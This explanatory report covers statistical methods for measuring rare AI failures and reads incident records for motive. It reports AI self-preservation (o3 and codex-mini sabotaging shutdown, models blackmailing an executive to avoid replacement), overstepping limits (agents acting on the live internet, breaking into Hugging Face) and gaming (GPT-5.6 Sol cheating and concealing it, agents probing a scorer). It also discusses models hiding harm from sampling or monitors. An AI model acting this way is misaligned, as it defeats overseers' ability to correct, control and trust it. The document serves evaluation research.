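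In the first of these cases, all the variance lies between contexts, so a tester who records the contexts can catch it by splitting the variance in the same way as for different wordings. Hägele and colleagues counted how many GPQA questions changed answers under resampling and, separately, how many changed majority answer when the examples changed, but their main score combines both sources. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how well language models' ratings of transcripts track the intended outcome, goes further. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings' squared errors comes from the model, the prompt, the item, the transcript and the interactions between them. This approach works only for circumstances that the tester has recorded, so the effect of an unrecorded cue would still be counted as noise.

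One commenter offered a better argument for linking scatter to goals. A highly capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to reach it and choose that way every time, so its failures should be consistent. Frequent scattered failures would therefore be evidence against the idea that AI systems become skilled before they acquire the intended goals. The commenter called the study "extremely weak evidence" on this question, though still worth having. That assessment seems about right, since the argument assumes that the best action does not vary with circumstances the tester cannot see.

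### Several kinds of failure in one number

Even genuine scatter can have different causes. A third LessWrong critic suggested that the study's measure combines three kinds of agent failure. The agent may lose track of information it read much earlier. It may never look for information it needed, even though it could have asked or checked. Or it may have the relevant information in view and still choose badly because its values are wrong for that situation.

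The critic proposed repeating each failed run with changes. If restoring the forgotten information just before the decision corrects the failure, the agent had lost track of that information. If explicitly prompting the agent to look for more information corrects the failure, the agent had failed to check. Failures that persist after both changes may come from the agent's values. The critic predicted that lost information would account for most of the incoherence, especially in long runs, but did not run the test.

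The edited reruns in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* were a similar test, but they covered only scenes built around known hazards, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is on ordinary tasks. Hägele and colleagues accept that describing complex incoherent behaviour in natural settings is still an open problem.

### Badly chosen training goals

The study requires a known target, so it says little about open-ended tasks or hidden objectives. Its authors also believe that their tasks involved no serious misspecification, meaning a mismatch between what training rewards and what developers intend. To show why this matters, they divide the bias into two parts:

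bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

Better training can shrink the variance and the first part of the bias, but not the second part. Suppose each part of the bias is 0.1 in the same direction and the variance is 0.36. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and error-incoherence is 0.9. If further training removes the first part and cuts the variance to 0.01, the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, and error-incoherence falls to 0.5. If the variance then disappears, error-incoherence is 0, and all the remaining error comes from the model competently pursuing a badly chosen goal.

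Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend relatively more research on misspecified goals and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in ways its developers did not intend. They expect fewer problems from coherent goals that nobody trained for, but they do not claim incoherent systems are safe. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and the plant melts down.

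### Why preferences can become more coherent while errors stay scattered

These results do not contradict the choice experiments, in which the preferences of more capable models formed fewer cycles, because preference coherence and error-incoherence are different properties. Preference coherence is the extent to which a model's choices between different pairs fit one ranking, and measuring it does not require a right answer. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error on a single question that comes from variation among its answers.

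The two can even move in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose agents choose repeatedly between A and B, B and C, and A and C, and the tester counts a choice as correct if it follows the ranking A, B, C:

| Agent | Share of cycles | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the ranking in 80% of choices | 16% | 0.8 |
| Follows the ranking in 99% of choices | 1% | 0.99 |
| Always picks A over B, B over C and C over A | 100% | 0 |

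An agent produces fewer cycles when it follows its ranking more reliably, but its remaining errors are almost entirely variance. The agent with the intransitive rule makes the same error every time, so its error-incoherence is zero even though no single ranking explains its choices.

The experiments also tested different kinds of behaviour. Most of the choice experiments asked for a short answer and combined many samples to estimate a ranking, which averages out much of the scatter. The rise in error-incoherence was clearest in long reasoning and long sequences of actions. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still act inconsistently when trying to bring one about. Its preferences might also depend on context, and a tester who mixed contexts would then count some of that dependence as variance.

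### What repeated runs reveal about goals

Repeated runs under fixed conditions show how often a model fails and whether it fails in the same way. A consistent error suggests a steady cause, though not necessarily a goal. A model that always answers B may believe that B is true, favour the second option in any list, or have learned to prefer what B leads to. To distinguish these explanations, the tester has to supply the missing fact, reorder the options or change the consequences of the answer.

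Scattered errors are some evidence against a simple goal that always requires the same action. They do not rule out a goal that an agent pursues with little skill, one that depends on an unrecorded condition, or one that many different actions would serve. Suppose an agent wants a software repair to fail, so it breaks one of ten unit tests, chosen at random in each run. Each test fails in 10% of runs, so if the tester scores the tests separately, as Hägele and colleagues did in their main analysis, error-incoherence is 0.9. If the tester scores only the repair as a whole, the agent fails every time and error-incoherence is 0.

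## Frequency estimates: when erratic behaviour defeats prediction

An overseer can sometimes decide whether to release a coding agent without knowing why it misbehaves. It may be enough to know that the agent will delete the wrong file at most once in 100,000 jobs. Setting such a limit requires no theory of the agent's goal, and random choices alone do not weaken it, as with the fair coin. The limit fails when later use differs from the tests, which can happen even if the agent's goal is clear.

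### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent does something harmful with probability p on each use, and a tester runs it n times. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent causes no harm in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm is about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 harmful acts in a million uses. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, since 0.9999^1000 is about 0.905. To show with the same confidence that an agent will cause harm at most ten times in a million uses, a tester needs about 300,000 runs without harm.

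This calculation does not require knowing what causes the harm. If an agent deletes a file whenever the disk is nearly full, a tester can still estimate how often this happens by drawing machines at random from those on which the agent will run. Nearly full disks will then be as common in the tests as in use, even if nobody records how full the disks are.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives examples of how developers and researchers report such counts. In a study of training against scheming, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found no misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 0.17% of its o1 model's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. In a sample that large, chance matters less than the monitor's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one honest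 response in 1,000, more than half of the flags would be false alarms.

Clean records also make it hard to tell whether a safety measure has worked. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs each, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically failed. It took a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that the fine-tuned model failed less often.

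### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A tester can get more information from each query by measuring how likely it is to produce a harmful response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A model might refuse a request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once. A single test would probably record a refusal, but the elicitation probability of 0.1% shows that the query carries some risk.

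Their method forecasts the riskiest query in a large deployment from the riskiest queries in a small test. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n scores above the level at which S is 1/n, so they extend the line to

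ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a

and convert this score back into a probability. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have one of at least 1%. These two points fix the line, and the other rows follow from it:

| One query in | −ln p | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
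| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | 26% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

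Many small risks can also add up without any single dangerous query. If query i has an elicitation probability of p_i, the probability of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

With 100,000 queries that each carry a risk of one in 100,000, this is 63%.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the method can fail when the test lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, whose scores may be no guide to the rare ones.

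Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts labelled "toxic". They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models. Their remedy was to train the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst risks about as much as training directly against them. A model trained this way may still have rare kinds of failure that its training prompts never triggered.

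### Estimating from a model's internals

A behaviour may be so rare that no sampled query comes close to causing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem. They estimated how often very small models, with one, two or four layers, would output a particular token when run at temperature 0 on randomly generated inputs. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods they compared could run the model only 65,536 times.

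One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) its new probability, then

P(rare output) = average over inputs drawn from q of [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the rare output occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from q produce the output, and each was 10,000 times less likely under p. The estimate is 0.1 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which measure how the token's logit changes with each part of the input, to find inputs that favour the output.

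The other approach does not require an example of the rare output. The researchers recorded the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs and split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. They then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part. Suppose the output occurs only when both parts are unusually large. Suppose also that among 1,000 inputs, two have a large first part and three have a large second part, but none has both. Direct counting gives an estimate of zero, but 2 × 3 = 6 of the million possible combinations would produce the output, so this method gives an estimate of six in a million. With 65,536 inputs there are more than four billion combinations.

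Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by combining activations, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in using the model's internals, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. They compare this case to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but estimating how often that output occurs is easy if one treats the function as random.

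Assuming independence makes the estimate too low if the two parts tend to be large together, and too high if they rarely are. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the assumption mainly leads to overestimates for the rarest outputs, while importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Their alternative breaks one very small probability into larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million chance is six successive one-in-ten chances. At each stage the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output, generates similar ones, and measures how many come closer still.

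This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but Wu and Hilton's method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. An overseer who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it, although frequent overestimates could direct attention to the wrong risks.

### Making rare failures common

Several studies from 2026 apply similar ideas to larger models and longer outputs by fixing the prompt and measuring how often random sampling produces a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why a single answer per prompt is not enough. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without any special tricks. With greedy decoding, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the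 requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from this altered model, and corrected the result with the importance sampling formula. The estimates largely matched those from plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If an agent sometimes deletes a file directly and sometimes through a faulty script, but the altered version almost always does it directly, a moderate sample will probably miss the script deletions and the estimate will be too low. Long outputs are also a problem because the correction multiplies together a probability ratio for every token. A ratio of 1.01 per token grows to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, so a few samples can dominate the result.

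Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tackle both problems by adjusting the model's weights. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far it moves from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. But the estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for a typical event fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

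Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse the effect of safety training. If p_M is a token's probability in the original model and p_N its probability in the fine-tuned one, they define a family of models by

ln p_α = ln p_M + α (ln p_M − ln p_N) − ln Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Positive values push further away from the safety training and make failures more common. The researchers measure the failure rate P at one such value, α*, estimate how steeply ln P changes there, and follow that slope back:

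ln P(−1) ≈ ln P(α*) − (α* + 1) × slope

In one batch at α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs (12%) failed. The estimate for the fine-tuned model would be about six failures in a million if the slope were 1.8, but two in a million if it were 2.0, so a small error in the slope has a large effect when extrapolating this far. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. For failures as rare as one in 100,000, about 1,000 labelled runs could replace hundreds of thousands.

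Such results suggest that rarity will become less of an obstacle, at least for people with access to a model's probabilities or weights. Most tests so far involve short answers to fixed prompts. An agent that works for hours and reacts to people and other programs is harder to measure, because its environment also affects what happens.

### When tests do not match use

Better estimates for one prompt do not predict which prompts people will use. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword their harmful requests, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million attempts. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. If users were equally likely to choose each rewording, that one alone would put the average rate of harmful answers above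 1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original question.

The researchers also used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of nearly all the same requests. This made the task easier than predicting responses to new kinds of request.

The rate of a behaviour always depends on the set of prompts used to estimate it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this explicit by using a separate model to define a distribution over prompts. They estimated how often 12 language models would produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of the separate model. Eshra and colleagues describe the estimates as controlled measures for comparing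 models, not as forecasts of behaviour in deployment.

An overseer with records of real use can draw test prompts from them. This solves much of the problem until users change their habits or the agent gets new tools. It does not help against someone who searches for harmful prompts that work. The average rate then matters much less than whether such a prompt exists and how hard it is to find.

### Runs that influence each other

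In the bound of 3/n, n is the number of independent runs. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 agents in ten groups of 100, and the agents in each group share files. In the extreme case, one agent's mistake spreads to its whole group, so either all 100 fail or none do. Seeing no failures is then equivalent to passing ten independent tests, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 26%.

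When failures are dependent, the same average can also describe very different daily outcomes. If a million agents each have an independent 0.3% risk of failing on a given day, the number of failures that day will almost certainly be between 2,800 and 3,200. If a faulty software update instead makes all of them fail together on 0.3% of days, the average is the same, but there are no failures on most days and a million on a few. Backups that can handle 3,000 failures may be useless on those few days.

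Agents can themselves make runs dependent on one another by leaving notes or files that later runs find. They can also coordinate directly, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The group may then be the unit to count, and testing agents in isolation gives little information about how the group behaves.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It breaks the link between tests and use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of tests. We write h_T for its harm rate in those and h_U for its rate elsewhere, including in real use. The measured rate is then

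r h_T + (1 − r) h_U

If the model never causes harm in a test it recognises, h_T is zero, and only the remaining tests tell us anything about real use. The table shows what 1,000 clean tests prove in that case, assuming that recognition does not depend on the task:

| Tests recognised | Tests that count | 95% upper bound on harm in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 20.6% | 794 | 0.38% |
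| 90% | 100 | 3.0% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

The second row uses a figure from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and OpenAI, who reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. At that level, little information is lost directly. The larger concern is that models may recognise the most important tests most often, since a scene with an obvious chance to misbehave can look artificial. Discarding runs in which the model mentions a test would still leave those in which it recognises one without saying so.

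The evaluation organisation METR (2026) draws a related lesson from its study of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasoned extensively about its evaluation environment, and its cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see. METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such problems, since they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in the measured rate could therefore mean less misbehaviour or better concealment, and evaluators could not tell which from the rate alone.

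Wu and Hilton suggest one way around evaluation awareness. A tester could define a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real situation some small probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic across that range. The tester would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. Their methods are still far from this, since they predict single tokens from models with at most four layers.

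### When the agent is playing against someone

In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an AI agent wants them to differ and chooses heads with probability q. An opponent who knows q can win with probability q by choosing heads or 1 − q by choosing tails, and will choose the side with the better chance. The agent does best by setting q to one half, which makes the opponent's better chance as small as possible.

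Game theorists call such a choice of probabilities a mixed strategy. The agent's goal is clear, but nobody can predict its next move better than by guessing. How often it makes each move in the long run is easy to predict, but only against a good opponent. If the opponent started choosing heads every time, a competent agent would soon choose tails every time.

When prizes are unequal, an observer can infer the wrong preference from the frequencies. Suppose the agent chooses heads with probability q. It wins 1 for a mismatch when it chose heads and 3 when it chose tails, and the opponent loses the same amount. The agent's average prize is 3(1 − q) if the opponent chooses heads and q if the opponent chooses tails. The agent protects itself best by making these equal, which gives q = 3/4. It chooses heads three times out of four, even though a win with tails is worth three times as much, because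 the opponent will mostly be guarding against tails. An observer who fitted the logit formula to these choices would conclude that the agent prefers heads.

The same reasoning applies whenever an agent responds to its overseer's actions. A harm rate measured under one system of checks may change under another, even if the agent's goal stays the same. A model could also, in principle, keep its harmful acts rare enough that sampling misses them.

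Overseers can use randomness too. If they review 10% of an agent's actions and the agent can't foresee which, every harmful act has a 10% chance of review, whatever the agent's strategy. After 22 harmful acts, the chance that a reviewer has seen at least one is 90%. This method doesn't require predicting the agent's behaviour, but it does require reviewers who can recognise harm, and the review comes too late if a single act would be a disaster.

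### Deciding what counts as a failure

A frequency also depends on how the tester scores each run. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and scored the results in three ways:

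| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and more runs would not remove that difference, because it comes from the scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes a task in the permitted way, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets the result by any means. The first rule may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which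 is why the interval is so wide.

METR also believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To predict how much honest work to expect, an overseer would therefore need the cheating rate under the instructions users will actually give.

### Ten runs out of 122

A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) combines several of these problems. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

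(s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The result is 4.5% to 14.4%.

This interval would be a fair summary if the 122 runs were independent tests of one agent in one setting. In fact, AISI tested seven models. Its counts imply that nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The same formula gives very different results for each group:

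| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The combined figure mostly reflects how many of the runs used Mythos 5. If AISI had used that model for every run, we would expect about 26 runs with unsanctioned actions instead of 10.

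Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so some of the nine runs may have influenced others. The runs also differed in their settings, because AISI was comparing two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. If the fault made unsanctioned actions more likely, the average depends on how many runs had it. The fault can't be the whole explanation, because some agents took such actions with correct instructions.

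The figure also does not carry over to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It was also unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. The usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better in a test, but a model that thinks no real people are involved may behave worse.

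A tester could get a more useful rate by repeating the Mythos 5 runs on a sealed copy of the internet, resetting the copy after each run, and using the faulty prompt in a random half of the runs. That would show how much of the 20.9% came from the prompt and how much from what earlier agents had left behind.

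## Incident investigations: reading motives from records of what agents did

An overseer may know that an agent took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs without knowing why it took them. After an incident, investigators usually start by reading the record of a single episode for signs of a motive. The record contains the agent's actions, its messages and often the reasoning it wrote before acting. If investigators still have access to the model, they can also rerun the episode with one thing changed. If several copies of the agent faced the same situation, they can compare what the copies did.

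These steps help only if rival explanations predict different results. For two explanations A and B, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

Suppose a coding agent deletes a file that its user wanted to keep, and the disk was full at the time. Perhaps the agent always deletes such files when the disk is full (A), or perhaps it misreads this kind of instruction half the time (B). The deletion only doubles the odds of A over B, because it was certain under A and had a probability of one half under B. Investigators then rerun the job ten times with plenty of free space, and the agent keeps the file every time. This result is also certain under A but has a probability of 1/2^10 under B, so the reruns multiply the odds of A over B by about 1,000. A rare slip would also leave ten clean reruns, so to test for one, the investigators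 would have to rerun the job with the disk full.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Researchers have applied this method most thoroughly to a dispute about whether AI models resist being switched off. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments by Palisade Research in which models worked through simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs so that it could continue.

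The researchers then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allows the shutdown cannot finish its task. The researchers therefore tried four prompts that specified which instruction took priority. Resistance fell but did not disappear. One model, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when instructed to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

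When Schlatter and colleagues asked the models to explain themselves, many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. Some said instead that they had put the developer's instructions ahead of the instruction to allow the shutdown, which was in the user's message. The researchers tested this explanation by moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's message. If the explanation had been true, sabotage should have become rarer, but it became more common, so the models had probably made it up afterwards.

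The researchers made two other changes to test for a wish to survive. Asking models to let "the machine" be shut down, rather than "yourself", reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Warning models that they would never run again increased resistance in every model tested. The researchers thought this might show survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances, but they also suspected that the models recognised such a dramatic warning as fiction.

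### What clearer instructions changed

At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) reran a similar experiment in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They started with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
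| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which it did in 7% of runs. In the other 93%, it often just tried to save its work or submit its answers early, rather than sabotage the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

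The model's written reasoning suggested confusion about the task. With no advance warning, the reasoning in 33% of the non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, this share rose to 89%, but the number of such runs fell from about 310 to about 140 because the total number of non-compliant runs fell from 930 to 160. The share rose because the warning had removed most of the other causes of non-compliance.

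OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. These results allow a strong test, because the two main explanations make different predictions:

| Change | If the model wants to finish its task | If the model wants to keep running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task | It complies | It resists | Full compliance at DeepMind |
| The prompt gives the shutdown priority | It complies, if it accepts this as part of the task | It resists | Full compliance at DeepMind, less resistance at Palisade |
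| The shutdown will be permanent | No change | It resists more | No change at DeepMind, more resistance at Palisade |

The first row is the most informative because a model that wanted to keep running would have had the same reason to resist after the maths problems as before them. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on Gemini's rate of resistance is 0.3%. For each OpenAI model, the bound is 0.6%.

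The test in the last row was less sensitive at DeepMind than at Palisade. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the threat of replacement to instructions that already produced full compliance, so a weak preference for staying on might have had no visible effect. Their clearest prompt both gave the shutdown priority and explained that the model should comply by requesting the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore can't be credited to the change in priority alone.

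A commenter on the Palisade post suspected that the models behaved as if they were still in training, where a program grades each finished task. To test this, the commenter wrote a prompt in which a model would earn its points by allowing the shutdown. Across four model settings, models resisted in one of 400 runs. When the prompt also warned that the model would never run again, they resisted in four of 400, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The commenter had adjusted the prompt using some of the same models, which makes the low rates less impressive but would not explain why the warning had so little effect.

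### Where the two sides still differ

Palisade's researchers replied that they agreed with much of this. They also thought the models were mainly trying to complete their task, and said they had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive. That fairly describes their original post, although it did discuss such a motive as one hypothesis.

Palisade's researchers disagreed with Rajamanoharan and Nanda about how much the results with clearer instructions proved. In Palisade's own tests, some models still resisted shutdown when told that it took priority over every other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and also found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. Palisade's researchers added that one can probably find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour, so finding one does not show how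 the model will behave under other prompts.

The same point applies to prompts that produce a bad behaviour. If one set-up in 100 produces it, a tester who tries 100 set-ups at random has a 63% chance of finding one that does, while a tester who tries two has only a 2% chance. Palisade's researchers said they had found resistance on roughly their second attempt. This is some evidence that resistance is not very rare, but it is limited because they had designed the set-up to look for it.

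Palisade's evidence shows that these models do not reliably allow a shutdown when someone tells them to. DeepMind's evidence rules out a strong survival drive as the explanation for what three models did in this environment. Both findings are compatible with a weak preference for staying on or with no such preference.

The disagreement about what this means for safety is more fundamental. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the models had done exactly this, resisting shutdown because it would have stopped them from reaching their goal, and giving way only because they cared more about explicit instructions. A model that works this out anew in every conversation would be dangerous even without a lasting wish to survive.

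One of DeepMind's researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model protects itself only to finish a user's task, the user can also tell it that allowing a shutdown always comes first. An agent with a goal of its own might ignore this instruction. The main question is therefore whether instructions will keep working in situations that nobody foresaw. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their instructions would. They regard the original result as evidence of a risk of accidents, which could happen even if neither the user nor the model intends harm.

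Another reader pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed a company executive to avoid replacement, even though they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. This counts against the view that resistance always requires a conflict with an assigned task. Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up, and thought all three had probably contributed.

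Palisade later tested more models and concluded that some leading systems can resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance can be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of those models could equally be evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that some future systems will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiments directly support only the first.

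### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the agents had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". By this account, the agents broke in to get the answers.

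METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked and that stealing answers was less important to them. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

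The best evidence for this is that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and within hours they had found a general method of producing the expected answer without solving the task. They did not simply submit the answers, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any obtained improperly. An agent that needed only the right answer would have had little reason to continue, but this belief gave an agent that wanted a passing score a reason to study the scorer.

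The belief was false, because OpenAI did not check the transcripts in this way. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An investigator who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have found their efforts pointless and might have looked for a more sinister purpose.

An AI system also labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

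| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

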